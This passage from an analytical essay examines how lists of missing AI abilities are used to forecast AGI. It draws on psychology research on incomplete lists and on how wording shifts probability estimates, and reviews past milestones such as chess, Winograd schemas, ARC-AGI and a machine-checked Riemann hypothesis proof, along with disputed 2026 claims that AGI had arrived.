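The forum writer's list of six necessary problems and Hassabis's list of missing abilities both date from 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts that language models can lead to human-level AI, named four missing abilities in a 2024 interview. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on current systems and sorted their weaknesses into five groups. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) set out three properties that any bridge from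 narrow to general AI must have, and judged how far larger models had supplied each.

| List | What AI lacks | How to tell when it is solved |
|---|---|---|
| Forum writer | Hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization, reliability | Expert judgement of the research, with no fixed tests |
| Hassabis | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistent performance, inventing scientific ideas | The Einstein Test, for invention only |
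| LeCun | Understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, planning | Benchmarks for some items, with no agreed pass mark |
| Akinrele and colleagues | Persistent state, goal-directed autonomy, self-monitoring, interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation | Benchmarks for some parts, such as revising beliefs |
| Kriuk | Adapting to new tasks without human retuning, changing its own structure | Count the settings that people still have to choose |

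Every list except Kriuk's includes planning and some form of lasting memory. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI researchers read much of the same work, and Akinrele and colleagues were summarising that work.

The forum writer and Kriuk disagree most clearly about generalization. The forum writer holds that language models have made no progress on it or on any of the other five problems. Kriuk calls scale "triumphant" on coverage, the first of Kriuk's three properties, which is the ability to handle a wide variety of tasks, including ones the system was not explicitly trained for. The disagreement is partly about words, because the forum writer warns against confusing generalization with doing many things, and gives the example of DeepMind's MuZero, which can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th. Still, a language model that writes a working program for a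 problem nobody has posed before is doing something MuZero could not, so "no progress" is hard to defend.

Kriuk's demand for structural change appears on none of the other lists. A large language model remains a language model even when a problem suits a decision tree (a simple flowchart of yes-or-no questions), but it can write and run a program that builds the tree. It is unclear why AGI would need more than that.

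When an item has no resolution criterion, it can be impossible to tell whether it has been solved. Hassabis put reasoning on his list in January 2025, for example, and AI systems have since won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and proved famous open problems. Either reasoning is now solved, or Hassabis meant something that mathematics doesn't test.

The forum writer leaves out criteria on purpose, arguing that people who measure a thing before they understand it end up measuring something else, such as how often someone smiles instead of how happy they are. The danger is real, but the writer also accepts that impressions of progress vary from person to person. Without criteria, two people with different impressions could never agree on whether a forecast had come true.

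Some of the writer's examples could become criteria for when a subproblem is solved. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned the game StarCraft II from 971,000 games played by people, or about 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. It then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A forecaster could call data efficiency solved when a system reaches the same level with no more practice than a professional player gets. Nobody has an equally simple measure for generalization or hierarchical planning.

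### What people do with an incomplete list

A forecaster who adds a remainder for missing problems has to judge how large it should be, and people are bad at this. The best-known evidence is an experiment about cars that won't start, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1978 and described again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

The experimenters showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. It had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 times a car failed to start would be due to each branch. Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. The experimenters told all the groups that the named branches probably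 didn't cover every possibility.

Someone who sees the shorter tree should move the probability of the missing branches into "all other problems". People moved only a small part of it:

| Who saw the shorter tree | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" should rise to | It rose to | Share of missing probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
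| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students to what was missing. They look less insensitive than that in the last column, although only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shorter one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports this second reading, since people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't fully correct for what was missing.

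Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Failing to think of causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and uncertainty about categories made it worse. If so, warning forecasters that a list is incomplete will not help much, because the students had that warning too.

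A list of necessary problems for AGI works like a fault tree. The failure is that AGI does not arrive by some date, and any one unsolved problem on the list is enough to cause it. If forecasters give too little weight to problems that nobody listed, AGI looks closer than it should. A second car experiment found that people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower total probability of a starting failure, from any cause, than people who saw the whole tree.

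The error can be large. Suppose the named gaps on a forecaster's list will take 43 months to close one after another, and the forecaster sets aside 14% of the total time for everything else, which makes the total 50 months. If the right share were 46.8%, as it was for the first group of students, the total would be 81 months. The car experiment can't show that the remainders in the superhuman coder forecasts, 9% to 20% of the total, were too small, because the experimenters knew which branches they had removed, whereas nobody knows what is missing from a list about AI.

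### How a description changes a probability

People also judge the same event as more or less likely depending on how it is described. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Splitting an event into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

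Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors judged the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. "None of the above" on the short list covers the same cases as the three extra diagnoses plus "none of the above" on the long one, so the two totals should match. Doctors with the short list gave these cases 50%, while those with the long list gave them a total of 69%. The doctors also put the chance of gastroenteritis at 31% with the short list but 16% with the long one.

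In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man in hospital with a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes. On average, they gave a 14% chance that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave hospital alive but die within a year, 55% that he would live between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the four averages add up to 164%.

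The effect persists when people know that chance picked the question, so Redelmeier and colleagues think it can't be fully explained by people taking a question about an outcome as a hint that the outcome is likely. In one such test, each person estimated what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number, and the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

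Unpacking can push a forecast of AGI in either direction. Asking forecasters whether AGI will arrive by 2035 "through larger models, a breakthrough in continual learning, automated research or some other route" unpacks success, so it should raise the chance they give. If they are asked instead whether AGI will fail to arrive by then "because of memory, planning, a shortage of chips, a war or some other obstacle", they should give AGI a lower chance, because the question unpacks failure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' list of ten steps also unpacks failure, since each step is something that could go wrong, while the critic who added a race, a scientific breakthrough and an economic boom was unpacking success.

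The forum post on Hassabis's list included a guess that people would forecast later dates for AGI if they forecast each missing ability separately. Support theory also suggests they would, whether or not the later dates are more accurate, so the shift would not by itself show that Hassabis was wrong.

Psychologists have found that unpacking an event into unlikely parts can lower its judged probability instead of raising it, so a long list of far-fetched obstacles might make AGI look nearer. These experiments also split an event into alternatives, any one of which would be enough, and did not test chains of required steps. They therefore offer only indirect support for Yudkowsky's complaint about the multiple stage fallacy.

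### Whether splitting a forecast makes it more accurate

An inconsistency between two answers doesn't show which is better, but the heart-attack experiment offers a little evidence. All four groups of physicians gave their outcome a higher probability than its frequency in published records of such patients. The four probabilities added up to 164%, so a physician who judged all four outcomes together and made them total 100% would have had to remove 64 percentage points. Splitting a forecast into a complete set of alternatives therefore provides a useful check. People seem not to need this check when there are only two alternatives. Medical students gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay and a 21% chance of dying during it, a total of 99%, even though different students answered each question.

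A cascade has no such check, because its steps can have any probabilities. Splitting a forecast into steps helps if people know more about the parts than about the whole and their errors on the parts partly cancel, but it does harm if the errors all point the same way. A forecaster who understates each of ten probabilities by a tenth of its value gets a product only 35% as large as it should be, while one who understates the overall probability by a tenth gets 90% of the correct value.

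In experiments where people estimate quantities, splitting the estimate into parts tends to help when they have very little idea of the whole, but it can make estimates of familiar quantities worse. AGI's arrival date is unfamiliar, which favours splitting. But forecasters may know no more about when researchers will solve hierarchical planning than about when AGI will arrive, and nobody can score either forecast yet. The only comparison available is informal. Lifland now prefers the date he chose by overall judgement to the earlier one his gap model produced.

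### Problems bypassed, half-solved or counted twice

A forecaster may list a subproblem that seems to need solving but doesn't. AlphaStar could not learn StarCraft II by trial and error alone, partly because the game requires hierarchical planning, or making plans within plans. DeepMind first trained the system to imitate human games, and it went on to reach the game's Grandmaster level without a solution to hierarchical planning. A forecaster who had made such a solution a condition for that result would have been wrong.

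Defenders of such a list can fairly reply that a shortcut through one task is not a shortcut to AGI. AlphaStar needed a huge stock of recorded games, and there is no similar record of people founding companies or inventing fields of science. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, makes a related point in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. When a language model does something impressive, people rightly conclude that it is more capable than they thought, but he finds that they often forget to conclude that the task also needed less general intelligence than they thought. The defenders' reply becomes weaker as researchers find shortcuts through more tasks, because AGI only has to do the tasks, by whatever means.

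Other problems are solved in tests but not in practice. A system that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time does well on a test of single steps. But if a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the system finishes only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. A forecaster who counts reliability as solved at 99% will expect effects that don't come until 99.9%. But a mistake doesn't always ruin the job. A coding agent can run its program, see that it fails and try again, which is one reason models now finish long software tasks. Retrying helps much less when mistakes are hard to notice, as in a summary of a company's accounts that somebody has to check by hand.

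People can also mistake a weak version of a solution for the strong one. Benson-Tilsen's example is self-play, in which a system improves by competing with copies of itself. Self-play gave DeepMind's AlphaZero endless practice at chess and Go, but children at play also invent the games, so AlphaZero's kind of self-play may not be the kind that AGI would need. Some people nonetheless concluded from AlphaZero that self-play would supply endless data for everything else.

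Two items on a list may be the same problem under different names. The forum writer illustrates data efficiency with a system that needs 1,000 photographs to learn to recognise bananas, and illustrates generalization by asking whether that system can recognise a cartoon banana. A system that formed a better idea of a banana might need fewer photographs and also recognise the cartoon. If six problems are independent and each has a 70% chance of being solved by some date, the chance that all six are solved by then is 12%. If they are really three independent problems, each listed twice, the chance is 34%.

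It is as easy to make the opposite mistake and list several problems as one. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, calls failure to generalize a "grab-bag" of specific learning failures, and if he is right, that one item on the forum writer's list should be several. The best reason to keep overlapping names is that a partial solution may solve the problem under one name but not under another. For example, searchable notes let a product remember a user's preferences without learning a new skill, and a list with a single entry for memory would not show that difference.

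### Problems that appear only on the way

Some obstacles can't be on anyone's list because nobody has got far enough to discover them. In 2023, two years before he published his list of signs, Newman wrote that as researchers solve parts of a hard problem, their estimate of its total size can grow as fast as their progress.

Newman's main example was the driverless car. Its makers can't send it out to learn about rubbish blowing across the road until it can stay in its lane, and it won't drive far enough to meet many fire engines until it can cope with rubbish. When the cars did reach city streets, people disabled them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and one drove into wet concrete. A 2007 race had set off a multi-billion-dollar contest to build such cars. Sixteen years later, when Newman was writing, they had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but still weren't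 ready for general use.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the rate at which new problems appear. Suppose a forecaster knows of n problems, and each solution reveals r new ones on average, with r below 1. The total number to solve is

n / (1 − r)

With five known problems, the expected total is ten if r = 0.5 and 25 if r = 0.8. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Assuming that the list is complete is the same as setting r to zero.

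The paradox doesn't show that the end is always far away. Driverless taxis eventually went into service, so the supply of new problems for that task was not endless. Newman also allowed that a particular task may be solved unexpectedly early because it needs less than full AGI. In 2023 he thought AGI was decades away. He noted that AI had succeeded only at tasks that a new employee could do in the first five minutes, with no background and no revision. That is no longer true of software, where models work for hours and correct their own mistakes. He also said that he knew of no argument that larger models would acquire long-term memory, and that doubt has held up better.

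### The dispute over "no blockers"

People who expect AGI soon often argue that researchers have overcome the obstacles earlier systems faced, so AGI could come at any time. Benson-Tilsen calls this the "no blockers" intuition. He objects that a bridge carries weight because somebody designed it to, not merely because nothing stops it, and that failing to see an obstacle to AGI isn't the same as having a design for it. He makes the same objection to the claim that "we just need X", where X might be memory, self-play or continual learning.

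He defines AGI as a system that can find new ways of figuring things out and use them to change the world on the scale that humanity has. In 2023 he gave it a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within the next 10 to 15 years, and his median arrival date was about 2075. He called the numbers little more than guesses.

Kokotajlo pointed out that things that grow tend to succeed unless something blocks them, and gave the example of farmers, who bred better animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen accepted the example but rejected the comparison to AI research, because breeders choose among animals that evolution has already made very capable, while AI researchers start from nearly nothing. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers were modifying working copies of human brains.

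He also considered the argument that with so many people trying, someone will find whatever is missing. He partly agrees, but thinks this is a reason to expect the missing ideas eventually, whereas people sometimes use it as though it showed that no ideas are missing.

The fullest answer comes from Demski, in Benson-Tilsen and Demski's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate. At the time Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. He agreed that language models were poor at truly new problems and needed far more data than people do. He doubted that these weaknesses were permanent, because AI companies had twice changed their methods when the old ones ran short:

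- A model that only predicts text is limited by what people have written.
- In 2022, companies began training models on people's ratings of their answers. A model trained this way is limited by how well people can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is a higher limit.
- In 2024, they added training on problems whose answers a program can check, which removes the human judge for those problems.

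Demski expected more such changes. At an earlier discussion, an audience member had compared the search for AGI to whack-a-mole, since each problem solved is followed by another. Demski accepted the comparison but thought it supported his view. In AI safety, he said, the first problem that researchers miss could be fatal. Capabilities researchers can fail as often as they like and try again, so they don't need a theory that covers every obstacle in advance. Nor do they have to solve every problem themselves. If AI becomes good enough at AI research, it can take over the work and later develop the abilities it still lacks.

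Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, arguing that intelligence probably requires several deep ideas about algorithms and that there is no strong evidence that researchers have most of them. He thought someone who doesn't know how many are missing should spread the forecast over many decades. He also argued that such ideas come rarely, even to geniuses, so freeing researchers from routine work would probably at most double the pace of discovery. He gave current methods less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030.

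Demski cited a contest in which small models learned language from about as many words as a child hears, and matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen replied that these models therefore did much worse than current ones. Both are right. The result shows that researchers can reduce the amount of data a model needs, but not that they could train a frontier model on as little as a child hears.

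The bridge objection is logically correct that seeing no obstacle doesn't mean there is none. It is less effective against Demski, who claims that a fast search with unlimited attempts will find the design. In a conditional forecast, the two sides disagree about the remainder, meaning how many ideas are missing from everyone's list and how quickly AI companies can find them.

Demski reported that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually assumed what it was meant to establish. He guessed that better training would fix this. Since 2025, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which supports his guess. But it is also consistent with Benson-Tilsen's view, because he expected AI to do very impressive work on problems that can be solved by manipulating existing concepts, and to struggle to invent new ones. A better test of his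 view would be whether mathematicians adopt concepts that AI came up with unprompted.

The speed of research is also unsettled. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before doesn't contradict Benson-Tilsen, who thinks most of what AI companies do is not on the path to AGI. Demski expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall after about 2030, because spending on computing can't keep growing at the present rate. He would count a lack of dramatic progress by then as evidence against current methods. He also says his median forecast moves from years to decades depending on whom he has been talking to, which suggests that neither side's arguments determine a specific forecast.

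### Making a better list

Forecasters can reduce these errors, though they can't avoid all of them. Since people underestimate whatever a list leaves out, a forecaster should include the unlisted subproblems as a separate item and estimate it from something other than how complete the list feels. One source is the record of earlier lists, which a forecaster can check for how many of the obstacles that turned out to matter had been named beforehand.

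Another way to estimate how many problems are missing is to compare lists that different people drew up separately, much as ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from how many marked ones they catch again. The forum writer lists six problems and Hassabis lists five. On a generous reading, they share three: hierarchical planning, memory and reliability. Hassabis's list therefore contains half of the forum writer's problems. If it also contains half of all the problems, the total is ten. Together the two lists name eight, so two are missing. On a strict reading, they share only hierarchical planning, and the same calculation gives 30 problems, of which 20 are missing. The estimate is unreliable because it depends so heavily on which names are taken to mean the same thing. It is probably also too low, because two people who know the same research will tend to miss the same problems.

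Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail, to limit the effect of wording. A forecaster who lists eight obstacles to AGI should also list the routes by which it might arrive despite them. Better still, one group could forecast from the obstacles and another from the routes. The difference between their answers would measure how much the description affects the forecast.

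When subproblems overlap, a forecaster can estimate how likely one is to be solved if researchers have already solved another. If that probability is close to 100%, the forecaster should merge the two or use the conditional probability.

Resolution criteria need the most work, as Benson-Tilsen found when readers of his essay asked what would change his mind. One of his answers was a system that performs as well as the language models of the day with 1/300 of the training data. He then saw that someone could meet this criterion without serving its purpose, by training a small model on the internal activity of a large one. He would reject that result, and others would accuse him of changing the criterion after the fact. He concluded that such tests are frustrating to write and that people should sometimes trust their judgement instead, as courts do when they decide a defendant's intent.

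A commenter proposed a stricter test, in which an AI would have to solve more than 95% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems starting only from the basic axioms of set theory, without ever having seen human mathematics. Benson-Tilsen asked what counted as human mathematics and whether the system could read other human writing. Once they had settled most of this, he agreed that a success would be astonishing, though he would have been much less sure at 25%. In a few paragraphs, the exchange produced a threshold, a list of forbidden shortcuts and a result that both sides agreed in advance to take seriously. Few items in the five lists have any of these.

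## What happened when named problems were solved

AI researchers have solved several problems that people once thought would require general intelligence or lead to it. Those claims are the closest thing to a track record for conditional forecasts of AGI, though few were stated precisely enough to score.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI. They count "if A, then B" as a valid prediction, because believing it changes what someone expects of the future. These conditional predictions include scenarios, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, and plans, such as building an AI by scanning and simulating a brain. But their analysis covers only the 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. For vague claims, they recommend working out what people would observe if the claim were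 true, without making it stronger or weaker. For a claim about a subproblem, that means working out what should have followed from its solution and checking whether it did.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They didn't say how soon anything would follow from such a machine. For chess itself, AGIRecord, a website that collects old predictions about AI, quotes Simon and Newell as expecting a computer to be world champion within ten years, unless the rules kept it out. In 1968 the strongest programs still played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction.

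Deep Blue's success at chess led to very little in the rest of AI. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second, using chips made for chess, and could do nothing else. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but winning at chess did not require general intelligence or lead to it.

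Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, distinguished two ways to write that history. One lists the tasks that programs learned to do, such as playing games or diagnosing disease. The other lists the functions that any intelligent system needs, such as representing knowledge, recognising things and acquiring new knowledge. The hope of 1958 was about functions, because Newell, Shaw and Simon expected a good chess program to play somewhat as people do, by picking out a few promising moves and reasoning about them. Deep Blue did the task with very fast search and did not address most of the functions.

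Forecasters who name a subproblem today face the same choice between a task, such as winning a mathematics contest, and a function, such as continual learning. Tasks are easier to check, but functions are closer to what AGI needs.

### Problems called AI-complete

Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if only a machine as intelligent as a person could solve it. The name is modeled on "NP-complete", a term for certain hard problems in the theory of computation. Mathematicians have proved that a program can efficiently convert any problem in a large class into an NP-complete one, so a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for the whole class. Nobody has proved anything similar for AI-complete problems, so the label expresses only a belief that solving them requires human-level intelligence. In the 1980s and 1990s, the usual examples were understanding language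 and interpreting images.

A claim that solving a problem requires AGI is unusually easy to test. If it is true, any machine that solves the problem is already an AGI, so there is no lag between the solution and AGI.

Conversation is the oldest candidate. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of this test in which each questioner talked to a person and a machine, then chose which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, questioners chose it 73% of the time. Yet GPT-4.5 was not an AGI by any demanding definition, and it scored only about 10% on a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. Some defenders of Turing's idea always had a harder test in mind, with expert questioners and several hours of conversation.

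Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd schemas in 2011 as a test that would be harder to fake than a conversation, which a chatbot can get through with jokes and evasions. One schema states that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and asks what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque and his co-authors chose questions that people find obvious but that they believed no program could easily answer from statistics about text. They argued that a machine that did as well as people would very probably be thinking in the full sense of the word.

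The best program in a 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge contest got 58% right, when guessing would get about half. By 2019, language models that had learned statistical patterns in text scored above 90%. Both of Levesque's original co-authors helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which concluded that the models had passed the test without acquiring general common sense.

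Agüera y Arcas's claim that language is "AGI-complete" is a newer and better version of the idea. As Musser explains it, predicting the next word takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in a language model, although people can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. A user can also, in a loose sense, convert almost any intellectual task into next-word prediction by writing it out as text and asking the model to continue.

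It is hard to say when a model has mastered language. If mastery means writing fluent sentences, models achieved it years ago, when they still failed at simple arithmetic. If it means correctly continuing any text, including a half-finished proof of an open conjecture, then it is equivalent to AGI, and using it as a condition doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive.

### Problems that were said to need new ideas

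Some people expect AGI to come from hard work and money, which Armstrong and Sotala call grind. Others think it needs insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, for example, but the announced dates are seldom absurd. Insight is much harder to predict, and nobody knows which insights are missing for AGI. Armstrong and Sotala therefore accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster can show that no insight is needed. People have also made the opposite mistake, saying that a problem needed insight when grind went on to solve it.

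In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun said that if someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. He thought that no text explains this, so no language model would ever learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". That prediction was wrong, as OpenAI's models were getting this right within about a year. His broader point, that text alone gives a poor grasp of the physical world, may still be right, and Khoja and Hiscott's evidence on intuitive physics supports it.

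The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, are harder to judge. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argued that making models bigger barely helped, since even GPT-4.5 scored only about 10%, while people score above 95%.

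For years, scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles supported Chollet's view that bigger models of the old kind would not be enough. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), he wrote that models had gone from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. At that pace, they would have reached 75.7% in about 2080. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before it answered, and had also trained it on the public practice puzzles. Chollet was therefore largely right that a new idea was needed, but it arrived much sooner than the trend suggested.

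A harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, replaced the first. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a contest to write programs that could solve them. The best program from the 1,455 teams scored 24%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, wrote on its website that new ideas were "still needed". In his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

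A year later, four teams scored above 85%, and the best reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In one of the leading systems, several agents write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another agent revises the results (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). The system uses an ordinary open language model, which Frieder compressed to fit the contest's chips and adapted to produce text faster. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

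This was mostly incremental work. Original design still mattered, because a tiny model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. But a forecaster who had read "new ideas still needed" and allowed a decade for them would have been badly wrong.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares how many actions the AI takes with how many people needed on their first try, so an AI that solves a game by trying everything gets a low score.

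Models did terribly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put those two models at 0.43% and 0.18%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give a best verified score of 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for one model, and later models have shown the same split:

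| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. An alternative harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the conversation when it gets long. Astra scored 96.7% with the alternative harness at its lowest reasoning effort setting, but only 62.7% with the standard harness at its highest.

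The effect was visible before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two settings, preserved reasoning and compression. In July, Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games without changing any model's weights. Their software made the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan its moves.

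Depending on the harness, ARC-AGI-3 was solved in July or September, or has not yet been solved. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the best score by December was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2. A forecaster who had written "given that an AI solves ARC-AGI-3" without naming the harness would now have to choose between these answers. The dispute over whether a product's searchable notes count as memory is similar.

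Before the launch, ARC Prize also thought that AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people, and it expected this difference to last. The difference disappeared in less than six months. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and set goals. That is consistent with its announcement at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It plans another test, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

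Chollet's conditional forecast for the games held up fairly well. As a commenter recalls in a Hacker News discussion with intenex, Chollet wrote in February that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the test, and that he expected models to master it in about a year. Models with preserved reasoning took seven months.

### The claim that AGI had arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra's release the start of "the AGI era" and said that, personally, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. It is therefore unclear which missing ability they thought Astra had supplied.

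The society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra against tests that people have proposed since 1950. A machine passes Nils Nilsson's employment test if it can do the jobs people are paid for, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test if it can walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set ten varied tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Nobody had tested Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. Its scores on the newer benchmarks ranged from 97.6% on very hard mathematics to 41.4% on a test of automating business tasks.

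The comparison also shows how solved subproblems can be overcounted. Soon after Brockman's remarks, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. AGI Society warns that abilities shown by several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. Someone who ticks off each subproblem when any system solves it can easily declare the list complete even though no single system can do everything on it.

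Other observers described what they thought was still missing. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that the model builds symbolic descriptions of its surroundings, an approach he had urged for years, but he expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged a rival model to be "almost" AGI. He used AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, a definition that leaves out most complete jobs.

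### A great theorem and an ordinary day's work

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They thought its age hinted that a proof wasn't close. The rule of succession that Davidson used for AGI also suggests this, since after 153 years without a proof it gives about an 8% chance of one in the next 14.

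The proof came in the fourteenth year. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and released it on 20 November. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The organisations behind Lean and its library confirmed it the next day, and other mathematicians have since cut it to about 76,000 lines.

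Proof checkers make it harder to distinguish exhaustive search from insight, because a system can use one to test idea after idea and discard the failures. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers think AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. For these problems, more computing seems to produce more insight. The ideas missing from AGI, if there are any, are different because nobody can state them as a conjecture. Researchers can test a candidate idea by training a model with it, but each test costs far more than checking a proof in Lean, and a good result on a small model may not hold for a large one.

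In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 65% of the marks on average and Claude Fable 5.2 earned 82%. A model can have a high average without meeting the standard on any task because a report can be mostly right and still need an employee to fix it before publication. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

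Benchmark scores run ahead of usefulness partly because companies train for what is easy to grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, also point out that benchmarks often measure progress against earlier AI rather than people. In their October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. The round covered 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the tasks and marking stayed the same, Anthropic's next model gained 17 points within weeks and OpenAI's gained none, although the two new models tie on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

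Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch AI sets a high standard. Still, the results count against the claim that Astra or Fable does most valuable work as well as people, which is the definition of AGI that Sarma and colleagues use. They also show that solving one problem can imply little about whether AI can solve another. Someone who made a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the condition for AGI in 2012 would have picked a problem that looked harder than any office job. AI solved that problem while still falling short at drafting a short research article.

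### Recent forecasts and what they got right

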